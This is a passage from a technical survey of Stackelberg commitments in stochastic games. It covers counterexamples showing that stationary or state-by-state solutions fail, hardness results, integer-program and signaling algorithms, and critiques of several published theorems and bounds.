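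The claim was plausible because the corresponding result for Nash equilibria is true. When one player uses a stationary policy, the other faces a Markov decision process and so has a stationary best response. Kakutani's fixed point theorem then gives a pair of stationary policies that are best responses to each other. The follower still has a stationary best response in a Stackelberg game, but the rest of the argument fails because the leader's commitment need not be a best response to any follower policy. In the running matrix game, the leader commits to an even mixture, although U would give it a higher payoff if the follower's choice of R were fixed.

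In the corrected version, Vorobeychik and Singh leave the theorem in place, label it "FALSE" and name two errors in a footnote. They had assumed that some leader policy is optimal from every state at once. They had also relied on backward induction, although what the leader does at one time affects what the follower does at another. In the new abstract, they state that stationary policies do not suffice outside a few special cases. By December 2012, Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues had described such policies as "generally not optimal" in *Computing Stackelberg Strategies in Stochastic Games*. Sandia National Laboratories, where Vorobeychik worked at the time, still lists *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* with its original abstract, which contains the old claim.

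### A threat that needs memory

In Vincent Conitzer's counterexample, play always moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to state 3, where it stays and the rewards are zero. The rewards in the first two states are as follows.

| State | Action | Leader's reward | Follower's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | follower plays L | −100 | 1 |
| 1 | follower plays R | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | leader plays U | 0 | −100 |
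| 2 | leader plays D | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both discount factors are 0.9 and the leader commits to playing U in state 2 with probability $p$. The follower's total is $1 - 90p$ if it plays L and $-90p$ if it plays R. L is better by 1 for every $p$, because a stationary leader punishes both actions equally. The follower therefore plays L, and the leader loses 100.

If the leader instead commits to U after L and D after R, the follower gets $1 - 90 = -89$ from L and 0 from R, so it plays R. A threat to play U after L with probability only 1/90 also works, because it makes the follower indifferent, and the friendly follower of the strong version then plays R. The full threat works for any discount factor of at least 0.01, so the follower does not need to be patient. The leader's loss of 100 could be made arbitrarily large, so the gap between the two commitments has no limit.

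Dibangoye and colleagues use a version of this game with a loss of 1,000 as a benchmark. Over three rounds, their algorithm gets the leader 0 if the policy can depend on history and −1,000 if it can depend only on the current state. Over six rounds, the payoffs are 0 and −2,000, respectively.

In this game, adding the follower's last action to the state fixes the problem. State 2 becomes two states, one that follows L and one that follows R. A stationary policy can then play U in the first and D in the second, and the leader gets 0 again.

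Remembering only the last round isn't enough in general, because the relevant action may lie further back. If there is an idle state between states 1 and 2, then by the time the leader can punish, the last action on record is a meaningless one from the idle state. Letchford and colleagues use this construction in a hardness proof, where $h$ idle states leave a leader that remembers only the last $h$ rounds with no record of the relevant action. A longer record helps, but if each player has two actions, recording the last ten rounds in full can turn every state into more than a million.

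Discounting limits how long a memory is useful. At a discount factor of 0.9, losing 100 after $n$ rounds outweighs a gain of 1 now as long as $100 \times 0.9^n \ge 1$, which holds up to $n = 43$. So a leader in this game never needs to remember more than 43 rounds, although a table covering every possible record of that length would be impractically large. *Making the Best of Limited Memory in Multi-Player Discounted Sum Games* (Gupta, Schewe and Wojtczak, 2015) proves that an optimal set of strategies exists within a given memory bound.

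Enlarging the state makes the right policy available, but a state-by-state method can still discard it. In the original game neither player influences the next state, so the theorem on leader-controlled transitions applies and solving state by state finds the best stationary commitment, although that commitment is poor. In the enlarged game, the follower's action determines which copy of state 2 comes next, so the theorem no longer applies. Suppose that playing U also reduces the leader's payoff by 1. A method that solves the states one at a time selects D in the copy reached after L, because D gives the leader a higher payoff there. This leaves the follower unpunished for playing L, so the follower plays L and the leader loses 100. The best stationary commitment is still to play U in that copy, and it never reduces the leader's payoff because the follower never goes there.

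### A game with no commitment that is best from every state

Bucarey and colleagues constructed a small game in which no single leader policy is optimal from every state. The game has a *waiting* state and a *final* state. Play stays in the waiting state for another round if the leader plays D and the follower plays L. Otherwise, it leaves that state for good.

| Waiting | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | −1, −2 | −2, −2 |
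| **D** | 0, 1 (play stays) | 1, 1 |

| Final | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | −1, −2 | −2, 1 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

Let the follower's discount factor be 1/2 and the leader's be $\gamma_L$. In the final state, the leader's best commitment is D. The follower is then indifferent and breaks the tie in the leader's favour by playing R, so the leader gets 2 in every round.

In the waiting state, the leader wants the follower to play R so that the game leaves that state. If the leader commits to D in both states, the follower does better to stay. Staying earns it 1 every round, for a discounted total of 2, while leaving earns it 1 once and nothing afterwards. The leader gets 0 when the follower stays. Two commitments make the follower willing to leave.

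Suppose the leader promises to play D in the waiting state and U in the final state, where the follower then earns 1 a round by playing R. Leaving is worth as much to the follower as staying, so it leaves. The leader gets 1 immediately and −2 in every later round, for a discounted total of $(1-3\gamma_L)/(1-\gamma_L)$.

The leader can penalize waiting by playing U one third of the time in the waiting state and D in the final state. The follower's expected reward in the waiting state is then $\tfrac13(-2) + \tfrac23(1) = 0$, whatever it plays. It gains nothing by staying, so it leaves. The leader expects 0 in the first round and 2 in every later one, for a total of $2\gamma_L/(1-\gamma_L)$.

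Bucarey and colleagues show that the leader's best stationary commitment from the waiting state is always one of these two. The table lists the leader's total for each and for the state-by-state solution.

| Leader's discount factor | Promise | Penalty | State-by-state solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1/2 | −1 | 2 | none exists |

The promise is better when $\gamma_L$ is below 1/5. But a leader that starts in the final state would never choose it, since it turns a gain of 2 a round into a loss of 2. No stationary commitment is best from both states, so the game has no stationary strong Stackelberg equilibrium. This holds even when the leader is completely short-sighted, since at $\gamma_L = 0$ the promise is worth 1 and the penalty 0.

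This affects methods that optimise over all stationary policies, because they need a weight for each starting state. In a Markov decision process, any positive weights lead to an optimal policy. But in this game with $\gamma_L = 1/8$, Bucarey and colleagues got the penalty when they gave the final state a hundred times the weight of the waiting state, and the promise when they reversed the weights.

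### A state-by-state solution that is poor, and one that is missing

Above 1/5, the penalty is the best stationary commitment from both states, but state-by-state solving doesn't find it. Take $\gamma_L = 1/4$. The final state is worth 8/3 to the leader and 0 to the follower. Suppose that the waiting state is worth 0 to the leader and 2 to the follower, as it is when the follower stays forever. The one-round game in the waiting state is then:

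| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | −0.33, −2 | −1.33, −2 |
| **D** | 0, 2 | 1.67, 1 |

The follower prefers L unless the leader plays U with certainty, in which case the follower is indifferent. Against L, the leader does best with D and gets 0. This solution reproduces the values used to compute it, so it is a fixed point equilibrium. The leader gets 0 from the waiting state, although the penalty would have given it 0.67.

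The one-round calculation misses the penalty because it fixes the follower's value of staying at 2. If the leader plays U a third of the time in this table, the follower expects 0.67 from L and 0 from R, so it still stays, and the leader only lowers its own payoff. The penalty works because the leader applies it in every later round too, which reduces the follower's value of staying to zero.

With $\gamma_L = 1/2$, the leader is patient enough to want to force a move to the final state. It loses 1 now by playing U, but the final state is worth 4, or 2 after discounting. Suppose value iteration starts with the correct values for the final state and zero for the waiting state.

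| Sweep | Leader and follower play | Value to leader | Value to follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, R | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | D, L | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | U, L | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | D, R | 3 | 1 |

In the first sweep, the follower expects a value of 0 from staying, so it leaves. That makes the waiting state worth 1 to the follower, so in the second sweep it prefers to stay. The leader's value halves, and by the third sweep the leader prefers to force an exit with U, which makes the follower lose 2. The waiting state is now so bad for the follower that it leaves at the first opportunity, and the fourth sweep repeats the first.

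Bucarey and colleagues prove that the game has no fixed point equilibrium when $\gamma_L$ exceeds 1/3, so more sweeps will not lead to convergence. They also prove that the cycle becomes longer as $\gamma_L$ approaches 1/3 from above. Policy iteration did not find the best stationary commitment at any of the discount factors they tried.

Even the penalty is not the leader's best commitment overall. Suppose that, still with $\gamma_L = 1/2$, the leader announces D for the first round and the penalty from the second round on. The follower earns 1 now and nothing later whether it stays or leaves. Since ties are broken in the leader's favour, it leaves, and the leader gets $1 + \tfrac12 \times 4 = 3$ instead of 2. The follower also gains, earning 1 instead of 0. No policy can give the leader more than 3 here, since it earns at most 1 in the round when the follower leaves and 2 a round afterwards.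 Unlike the threat in Conitzer's example, this policy doesn't depend on the follower's past actions, but it does depend on the round number, so it isn't stationary.

### A solution that value iteration misses

Value iteration can also fail even when a good solution exists. In another two-state game from Bucarey and colleagues, with both discount factors at 1/2, one pair of policies is both the best stationary commitment from every state and a fixed point equilibrium. It is worth 0.27 and 0.54 to the leader in the two states, and 1.46 and 0.91 to the follower. Value iteration started from zero did not converge to this pair, and policy iteration behaved similarly. Only direct optimisation over stationary policies found it.

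A likely reason is that the leader has two equally good strategies at the solution. In the first state, the leader gets 0.27 either by always playing its first action or by playing it about 54% of the time, which draws a different reply from the follower. The follower gets 1.46 in one case and about 0.53 in the other. A tiny error in the estimated values can therefore switch the leader from one strategy to the other and change the follower's value by 0.93, which then disturbs the next sweep.

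### The centipede game

The games so far involve infinite play, mixtures or ties. Dibangoye and colleagues show the same kind of failure in the centipede game, which has only four moves and no chance events.

| Who stops | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, at move 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Follower, at move 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Leader, at move 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Follower, at move 4 | 2 | 4 |

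Backward induction starts at move 4, where the follower stops. At move 3 the leader stops, because stopping gives it 3 and continuing gives it 2. At move 2 the follower stops to get 2 instead of 1, and at move 1 the leader stops to get 1 instead of 0. The leader therefore gets 1 and the follower gets 0. But if the leader commits in advance to continuing at both of its moves, the follower's best response is to continue at move 2 and stop at move 4, which gives the leader 2 and the follower 4.

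Their Proposition 2.1 concerns a method for improving a leader's policy one stage at a time. The method starts with a policy that depends only on the current state and computes both players' values under it. At one stage, it then chooses a new mixture for the leader and a reply for the follower that give the leader the most, provided that the follower still gets its previous value. The resulting policy may not be part of a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, even if this step leaves the policy unchanged.

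The proof uses the policy that backward induction produces. At move 3, the leader gets 3 by stopping and 2 by continuing. At move 1, it gets 1 by stopping and 0 by continuing, so the step changes nothing at either move. Yet the leader could get 2 by committing to continue at both moves. Changing only one move doesn't help, even if the leader allows for the follower's new reply. If it continues only at move 1, the follower stops at move 2 and the leader gets 0. If it plans to continue only at move 3, the game still ends at move 1 and it gets 1.

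The leader can do even better by randomising. Suppose it always continues at move 1 and stops at move 3 with probability $x$. A follower who continues at move 2 expects $x + 4(1-x) = 4 - 3x$, which is at least 2 when $x \le 2/3$. At $x = 2/3$ the leader gets $2 + x$, or about 2.67.

In Dibangoye and colleagues' tests on a six-stage centipede game, a leader whose policy depended only on the current state got 4.67, the same as one with memory, while backward induction got 1. A good policy that depends only on the state therefore exists in this game, but solving one stage at a time misses it. In Conitzer's example, by contrast, no policy that depends only on the state is good.

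### Later moves and earlier choices

These failures share a cause, which the centipede game shows most clearly. Let $x$ again be the probability that the leader stops at move 3. Once play has reached move 3, the leader expects $2 + x$ and should stop for certain. Before play starts, its expected payoff from letting the game continue at move 1 is

$$W(x) = \begin{cases} 2 + x & \text{if } x \le 2/3, \\ 0 & \text{if } x > 2/3. \end{cases}$$

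The two calculations agree up to $x = 2/3$. Beyond that, the follower stops at move 2, so play never reaches move 3. The leader's plan for a late move affects both what it earns there and whether the follower continues to it. A Bellman equation includes only the first effect, because it computes the value of move 3 as if play had already reached it.

The leader's late move has the same double role in the other examples. In Conitzer's game, the leader gains nothing in state 2 by punishing there, and punishing helps only through its effect on what the follower does in state 1. In the waiting game, the follower leaves now because it expects U in later rounds. A leader that re-optimises when the time comes would drop the punishment if punishing lowered its payoff at all, and it would stop for certain at move 3. A follower who expects this would no longer respond to the threat or the promise.

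Control theorists call this time inconsistency, and *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) describes Simaan and Cruz's feedback solution as a response to it.

A fixed point equilibrium avoids the problem in the same way, but it never gives the leader more than the best stationary commitment does. In such an equilibrium, the follower's policy solves its Bellman equation against the leader's policy, so it is a best response to that whole policy. The leader could therefore get at least as much by committing to the same policy.

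Whether solving state by state is an error depends on whether the leader can commit to a policy for the whole game. A government that can't bind its successors, or a firm that can change its prices tomorrow, may be unable to make credible threats, and a state-by-state solution then describes its position correctly. A leader that can commit should instead use a method that chooses its policy in all states together, or one that keeps track of how the follower might have behaved so far, unless the follower ignores the future or promises about later play can't help the leader, as in zero-sum and team games.

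## Computing the best commitment in general games

For a leader that can bind itself for the whole game, the best commitment is usually hard to compute. The difficulty depends on how many past rounds the leader can remember and on whether it can send the follower signals. Letchford and colleagues classified all six combinations of memory and signaling.

| | No memory | Memory of the last $h$ rounds | Unlimited memory |
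|---|---|---|---|
| **Without signals** | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| **With signals** | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial-time approximation |

A polynomial-time method for any of the NP-hard cases would also yield one for thousands of other problems with no known polynomial-time method, such as scheduling and route planning. The hardness results hold for every positive discount factor. The two hardness proofs show why the leader with the most options has the easiest problem.

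### Where the difficulty comes from

The proof for a leader without memory starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", and the question is whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. Letchford and colleagues turn the list into a game. Chance first picks a clause. In that clause's state, the leader names one of its three terms, and the follower chooses whether to let the leader collect a reward of 1. Each variable also has a later state where only the leader acts, playing "true" or "false", and this choice affects only the follower's payoff. The payoffs are set so that the follower lets the leader collect the reward after naming "x" only if the leader is certain to play "true" for x, and after naming "not-x" only if the leader is certain to play "false".

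The leader therefore gets a total of 1 exactly when its choices for the variables make every clause true. Each choice applies to all the clauses that mention the variable, so the leader cannot optimize each state separately. Signals do not help, because a leader without memory cannot match its later choice to an earlier signal. A leader that remembered which clause it came from could play "true" after one clause and "false" after another, so the proof for limited memory needs the idle states described in the previous section.

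This construction fails with unlimited memory, so Letchford and colleagues instead use the knapsack problem, in which someone must pick items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and there are three items.

| Item | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 5 |

In the corresponding game, the follower first decides whether to enter or to leave at a cost of 10. If it enters, chance picks an item. The follower can hand the item over, which costs it the item's weight and gives the leader the item's value, or it can refuse. After a refusal the leader decides whether to punish the follower by the same weight. (Letchford and colleagues scale the payoffs to cancel out the discounting and the one-in-three chance of each item.)

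If the leader is certain to punish, the follower is indifferent and hands the item over. If the leader punishes only some of the time, the follower refuses, and the threat only makes entering less attractive. The leader therefore has to threaten each item fully or not at all. If the threatened items weigh more than 10 in total, the follower leaves. The leader does best by threatening B and C, for a total of 17.

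A leader with signals can threaten part of an item. When chance picks B, the leader can announce 80% of the time that it will punish a refusal, and otherwise announce that it won't. The follower then hands B over 80% of the time, at 80% of the cost. By always threatening A and threatening B 80% of the time, the leader uses up the limit exactly and gets $12 + 0.8 \times 9 = 19.2$. A knapsack is easy to fill optimally when the items can be cut, since one can take them in order of value per unit of weight. Signals help both the leader and the computation by replacing all-or-nothing choices with proportions.

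### Integer programs for stationary policies

If the leader has no memory and no signals, its policy at least has a finite description, with one mixture for each state. Vorobeychik and Singh use this to write the whole problem as a single optimisation over all states. Its unknowns are the leader's probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$, both players' values $V_L$ and $V_F$, and a number $\phi(b \mid s)$ that is 1 if the follower plays $b$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. Let $Q_i^{\pi}(s,b)$ be what player $i$ gets if the follower plays $b$ in $s$ and the values $V_i$ apply afterwards. With $\beta(s)$ as the probability that play starts in $s$, the program maximises $\sum_s \beta(s) V_L(s)$ subject to

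$$0 \le V_F(s) - Q_F^{\pi}(s,b) \le \big(1-\phi(b \mid s)\big) Z, \qquad V_L(s) - Q_L^{\pi}(s,b) \le \big(1-\phi(b \mid s)\big) Z$$

for every state and follower action, where $Z$ is a very large number. The left-hand inequality makes the follower's value at least as high as any action would give it. For the action the follower actually plays, the right-hand sides are zero, so $V_F(s)$ equals the value of that action and $V_L(s)$ cannot exceed what the leader gets from it. For all other actions $Z$ makes the upper limits irrelevant. Unlike the state-by-state methods, the program lets the follower's values change whenever the leader's policy does.

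That flexibility is also what makes the program hard, because it multiplies the unknown probabilities by the unknown values. Vorobeychik and Singh remove these products by allowing only a few probability levels, such as 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, with a yes-or-no variable $d$ for each level. The product of a yes-or-no variable $d$ and an unknown $X$ can be written with linear constraints on a new variable $w$:

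$$X - Z(1-d) \le w \le X + Z(1-d), \qquad -Zd \le w \le Zd.$$

If $d = 1$, the first pair forces $w = X$, and if $d = 0$, the second forces $w = 0$. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers handle much better.

Vorobeychik and Singh compared the two programs on 100 random games with two actions per player, discount factors of 0.95 and five probability levels.

| | Leader's average payoff | Average time |
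|---|---|---|
| Exact program, 5 states | 9.83 | 375 s |
| Discretised program, 5 states | 10.16 | 5 s |
| Exact program, 6 states | 9.64 | 1,964 s |
| Discretised program, 6 states | 11.26 | 25 s |

The discretised approximation gave better policies than the exact program because the solver for the exact program can stop at a local optimum, even with ten random restarts. That solver also failed to find any valid solution in a fifth of the games. But solving the approximation still takes exponential time in the worst case. Adding one state made it almost five times slower, and at that rate ten states would take over three hours.

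Their bound on the loss from discretising is false in general. It multiplies the largest distance from a probability to the nearest allowed level by a sum of the leader's payoffs. Suppose the running matrix game has a third follower action M, which always pays the follower 0.51 and the leader 10. M is the follower's best reply when the leader plays U with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51, so the leader can get 10. If the leader can only use probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the follower never plays M and the leader gets at most 2.33, but according to the bound it should get at least 6.67. The proof assumes that a reply that is best against some mixture is also best against a nearby allowed mixture, which fails when the reply is best only in a narrow range. A fine enough grid fixes this example, but how fine it has to be depends on the follower's payoffs, which do not appear in the bound.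 With any grid, the program returns a commitment the leader can make, so its value is a lower bound on the value of the best commitment.

Vorobeychik and Singh applied the method to the patrol boat in Newark Bay and New York Harbor. An attack succeeds unless the boat moves to the same target in that round. The boat cannot go directly between the two most valuable targets because they are not adjacent. They model a risk-averse attacker by replacing a payoff $u$ with $1 - e^{-\alpha u}$, and the game is then no longer zero-sum. An attacker with $\alpha = 1$ values an even chance of 1 or 0 as much as a certain payoff of 0.38, and one with $\alpha = 5$ values it as much as a certain payoff of 0.14.

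They solved the game for risk-neutral attackers and for these two values of $\alpha$, with discount factors of 0.1, 0.75 and 0.999. The more the attacker disliked risk, the more targets the boat visited with positive probability, since uncertainty alone then deters an attack. This effect shrank as the players became more patient. A patient attacker faces little risk because it can wait until the boat has committed to one of the two best targets and then attack the other.

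### Improving a stationary policy step by step

Kudo and Akimoto use policy iteration to search for good stationary policies, which avoids solving one large program. The usual version can make the leader worse off because it chooses a new mixture in each state assuming that the follower's future values stay the same. Their version first computes the follower's best response to the entire new policy. Let $V^{f}(s)$ be the leader's value from state $s$ when it commits to $f$ and the follower best-responds. A new policy $g$ is acceptable if, in every state, the leader gets at least $V^f(s)$ by using $g$ for one round, with the follower playing its best response to $g$, and then collecting the old values. They prove that $V^g$ is then at least as high as $V^f$ from every state. Since the follower's reply to $g$ is the same in every round, each additional round of $g$ cannot lower the leader's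 total.

The algorithm repeats this step, choosing the acceptable policy with the highest weighted average over states. The leader's values never fall and always converge.

It is less clear what they converge to, because there may be no commitment that is best from every state, as in the waiting game. Kudo and Akimoto give another example, by Alain Jean-Marie, with two states. If the leader plays its first action, the follower can stay, which gives the leader 1 and the follower 0, or move to the other state, which gives the leader 0 and the follower 1. If the leader plays its second action, the follower loses 3 and has to move. With discount factors of 1/2, the leader can keep the follower in either state by threatening to play the second action in the other. The leader then gets a discounted total of 2 if play starts in the state where the follower stays and 1 if it starts in the other,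 and no commitment gives it 2 from both.

They therefore aim for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy does at least as well from every state and better from some. If one commitment is best from every state, it gives the only Pareto-optimal outcome. The algorithm is guaranteed to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome only if the leader's discount factor is zero. Otherwise, they prove only that if another policy beats the result from some state, its gain from at least one state is at most $\gamma_L$ times its largest gain. At a discount factor of 0.9, this still allows another policy to give the leader 10 more from one state and 9 more from all the others.

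Even a Pareto-optimal policy can be a poor commitment from the state where play starts. In the centipede game of the previous section, a leader that stops at both of its moves gets 1. This policy is Pareto-optimal because only policies certain to stop at move 3 are worth 3 from there, and none of them gives the leader more than 1 from the start. Yet another policy would give the leader 2.67 from the start. The algorithm's result depends on the initial policy. If the leader initially stops at move 3 with probability at most 2/3, the algorithm raises that probability to 2/3 and no further, because a higher one would make the follower stop at move 2. The leader then gets 2.67. If the probability starts above 2/3, the algorithm does not lower it, because that would reduce the leader's value from move 3, and the leader gets 1.

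Each step also requires a search over whole policies, because the leader cannot pick its mixture in each state separately. Kudo and Akimoto suggest splitting up the policy space to speed up this search, but they list an efficient update rule as an open problem. Giving up the best commitment from the starting state guarantees that the leader never gets worse, but it does not guarantee anything about the running time.

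### Signals and achievable payoffs

Signals change both what the leader can achieve and how hard it is to compute the best commitment. How much the leader gains depends on when it sends them, as a three-state example without discounting from Letchford and colleagues shows.

| State | Who moves | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | follower | stop: leader 0, follower 2 | go on to state 2 |
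| 2 | follower | stop: leader 2, follower 1 | go on to state 3 |
| 3 | leader | U: leader 0, follower 3 | D: leader 0, follower 0 |

The leader gains only if the follower stops in state 2. Without signals, the follower stops there only if it expects at most 1 from state 3, but then it prefers to stop in state 1 and get 2. With signals, the leader can toss a coin to choose between U and D, and announce the result when the follower reaches state 2. After U the follower continues and gets 3, and after D it stops and gets 1. It therefore expects 2 from continuing in state 1, the same as from stopping there, so it continues and the leader gets 2 half the time.

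If the leader announced the result before the follower's first choice, the follower would take 2 at once whenever the coin came up D. If the leader waited until state 3, a follower in state 2 would expect 1.5 from continuing and would never stop there. In both cases the leader gets nothing.

Signals can even be worth more than commitment. Letchford and colleagues construct a game in which two players who can follow a shared coin toss but cannot commit each get about 0.5, while a leader who can commit but not signal gets at most $2\varepsilon$, for arbitrarily small $\varepsilon > 0$.

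To compute commitments with signals, they adapted QPACE, an algorithm that MacDermed and colleagues published in 2011 for finding all correlated equilibria of a Markov game. QPACE stores a set of payoff pairs for each state, which contains every pair the players could achieve from there. The sets start out too large, and each sweep shrinks them in three steps:

1. For each pair of actions, it combines the immediate rewards with the sets of the possible next states, which gives the total payoffs the players could expect after that pair.
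2. It discards any plan that a player would rather disobey.
3. It solves one linear program for each of a fixed list of directions to find how far the remaining payoffs extend, and these limits define the new set.

In the second step, let $x(a,b)$ be the probability that the plan selects the pair $(a,b)$, and let $q_F(a,b)$ be the follower's total payoff if it obeys. A follower told to play $b$ must have no reason to play $b'$ instead:

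$$\sum_a x(a,b)\, q_F(a,b) \ \ge\ \sum_a x(a,b)\big[\, r_F(s,a,b') + \gamma\, g_F(s,a,b') \,\big].$$

Here $g_F$ is the lowest future value that the leader can force on the follower after the follower disobeys. An ordinary correlated equilibrium also needs this kind of constraint for the leader, but a leader that can commit doesn't need one, so Letchford and colleagues delete the leader's constraints. The same change turned the linear program for correlated equilibria into one for commitment in matrix games. The products of $x$ and $q_F$ aren't a problem because the program can treat each one as a single unknown.

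The modified algorithm reaches any accuracy $\varepsilon$ in polynomial time. The set it returns contains every exact solution, and in the other solutions the follower can gain at most $\varepsilon$ by disobeying. In tests, the running time grew linearly with the number of states, the number of action pairs and $1/\varepsilon$. The modified algorithm has fewer constraints than the original but was not noticeably faster, because each linear program starts from the previous solution and needs little further computation. Signals and unlimited memory together make the problem tractable, but the leader must be able to send credible recommendations throughout the game and to punish disobedience however much this lowers its own payoff.

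Letchford and colleagues then measured how much commitment is worth in typical games. For each setting, they averaged over 1,000 random games, most with five states, two actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. They compared the leader's payoff under its best commitment with its payoff in two equilibria. The first was the correlated equilibrium that is best for the leader, and the second was the equilibrium given by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a standard bargaining rule that favours equal gains for both sides.

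Letchford and colleagues report that the best commitment gave the leader only slightly more than its favourite equilibrium, and that both gave it far more than the bargaining outcome, so most of the leader's gain came from choosing the equilibrium. The extra value of commitment shrank when the players had more actions and when the discount factor rose. Patient players can punish each other in later rounds, which makes many threats credible without commitment. The discount factor affected the follower even more than the leader. When it was low, the follower did about as well as the leader, but patience gave the leader more ways to push the follower towards outcomes it disliked.

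These averages come from games with random payoffs, where the players' interests are mostly unrelated, so they are weak evidence about structured games such as patrols. All the solutions compared use signals, so the tests do not measure how much a leader would lose without them.

### Games in which the players take turns

*Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2024) gives an exact algorithm for the best commitment with signals in games where only one player moves in each state and play never returns to a state it has left. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the number of digits in the payoffs and probabilities. The leader reveals each recommended action only when play reaches the state where the follower needs it. The method covers turn-taking games with a fixed last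 round if the state includes the round number, but it does not cover games with simultaneous moves, even those with a fixed last round.

The method first uses backward induction in a zero-sum game to find each state's punishment value, the lowest payoff to which the leader can hold the follower from that state. In the three-state example above, these values are 0 in state 3, 1 in state 2 and 2 in state 1. The follower obeys as long as each recommendation leaves it with at least the punishment value of its current state. The leader then never has to carry out the punishments, so they don't reduce the leader's payoff.

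This minimum depends only on the state because the players take turns. If they moved simultaneously, a recommendation would also give the follower information about the leader's current action, so the follower's gain from disobeying would depend on the recommendation.

It remains to plan for both players, subject to a minimum payoff for the follower in each of its states. For each state and action, the method considers the Pareto frontier, the curve of the best payoff combinations the two players can still reach. From state 2 of the example, the leader and follower get (2, 1) if the follower stops, or (0, 3) if it continues and the leader plays U. The leader can also reach any point on the straight line between these by tossing a coin and announcing the result on arrival. The leader prefers (2, 1), but the follower must expect at least 2 in state 1. The leader's best point that satisfies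 this constraint is (1, 2), halfway along the line, which corresponds to the coin toss from before.

In larger games a frontier can have exponentially many corners, so storing all of it would take too long. Zhang and colleagues compute only the point where the follower gets exactly its minimum. For a given weighting of the two players' payoffs, they find the best point on the frontier by recursing through the later states. They then use binary search on the weights to find the two corners on either side of the minimum, and mix them. The method stores every answer, so it never repeats a calculation.

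The halving takes a polynomial number of steps because the corners cannot be too close together when the leader can commit. If neither player can commit, both need a minimum payoff, and the corners can be so close that the same procedure finds only an approximate solution.

Earlier polynomial-time methods measured a game's size by its tree, in which every possible history is a separate branch. Zhang and colleagues illustrate how large the tree can be with a version of Nim in which two players take turns removing one or two matches. With 30 matches, the game has about 60 states, one for each number of matches left and each player to move, but it can unfold in more than 1.3 million ways.

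Without signals, a leader can sometimes use the history of play to tell the follower what to do next. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (Aradhye, Bošanský and Hlaváček, 2021) studies turn-taking games on graphs, where the players receive payoffs only at the end. If the leader randomises between two routes to the same state, both players see which route it took, so the route can act as a signal. The leader's policy needs only a public record of the past whose size grows linearly with the graph. The record lists the recommended actions, and if the follower ignores one, it switches permanently to a "red flag" under which the leader punishes the follower.

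With this record, Aradhye and colleagues find the best commitment in polynomial time, even on graphs with cycles, provided the game has no chance moves. With chance moves, the problem is NP-hard again. In the knapsack game, for example, chance picks the item and the leader has no earlier move to use as a signal. For games with chance moves, Aradhye and colleagues also extend a polynomial-time approximation method from game trees to graphs without cycles.

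### Planning over credible sets

Dibangoye and colleagues drop the restrictions on turns, chance and signals and require only a fixed number of rounds. In their model, each player sees the states and its own actions, but learns the other's action only if the state reveals it. The leader plans over what they call credible sets, which are the sets of distributions over past play introduced in an earlier section. Each set has one distribution for each way the follower may have behaved.

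The centipede game illustrates this for a leader that doesn't randomise. After each move, the set contains the possible positions in the game and what the players have received.

| Leader's plan | Possible endings, depending on the follower | Follower's favourite | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at move 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Continue at move 1, stop at move 3 | (0, 2) or (3, 1) | (0, 2) | 0 |
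| Continue at both moves | (0, 2) or (2, 4) | (2, 4) | 2 |

Once the plan is complete, the leader's payoff comes from the element of the set that the follower likes best, with ties broken in the leader's favour. The set for a plan to stop at move 3 still contains the (0, 2) ending, which backward induction misses. Dibangoye and colleagues prove that planning over these sets preserves the value of every leader policy.

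The sets grow quickly, so the method also discards redundant elements. If two elements have the same probabilities for the current state, but the first has given both players at least as much reward so far and at least one player more, the method can discard the second. This works for leaders whose policies depend only on the current state, since their future behaviour is the same after either element.

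Even so, there are infinitely many credible sets. Dibangoye and colleagues adapt point-based value iteration, a technique for single-agent problems with hidden states. It samples some sets by simulating play, computes the leader's value at each with a mixed-integer program, and uses the nearest sample for all others. If the sampled sets are never further than $\sigma$ from any reachable one, rewards are at most $m$ in size and the game lasts $\ell$ rounds, they bound the leader's loss by

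$$\frac{2m\sigma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[1 + \ell\gamma^{\ell+1} - (\ell+1)\gamma^{\ell}\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and six rounds, the bound is about $30\,m\sigma$. No two policies differ by more than $9.4\,m$ over six rounds, so the bound is informative only if $\sigma$ is below about 0.3.

A more basic problem is that the proof also relies on a false theorem, which says that the leader's value changes continuously with the credible set. The running matrix game is a counterexample. When the leader plays U with probability 0.5, the follower is indifferent and the leader gets 2.5. At 0.501 the credible set is almost identical, but the follower strictly prefers L and the leader gets about 0.5. Optimal commitments usually lie at such ties, so the bound gives the leader no guarantee at the commitments that matter most.

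Cutting an infinite game off after $\ell$ rounds raises the same difficulty. Dibangoye and colleagues show that if $\ell$ is large enough, the ignored rounds change the payoff of any fixed pair of policies by at most $\varepsilon$. But a difference of $\varepsilon$ can change the follower's reply, which may change the leader's payoff by much more.

The experiments do not depend on these guarantees. Dibangoye and colleagues tested five games with a time limit of ten minutes per run. They report the following leader payoffs and running times for six rounds.

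| Game | Credible sets, with memory | Credible sets, current state only | Backward induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 4.67 (3.7 s) | 4.67 (0.1 s) | 1 (0.2 s) |
| Conitzer's threat game | 0 (0.03 s) | −2,000 (0.03 s) | −2,000 (0.03 s) |
| Cooperative tiger game | 120 (0.5 s) | 120 (0.3 s) | 120 (0.2 s) |
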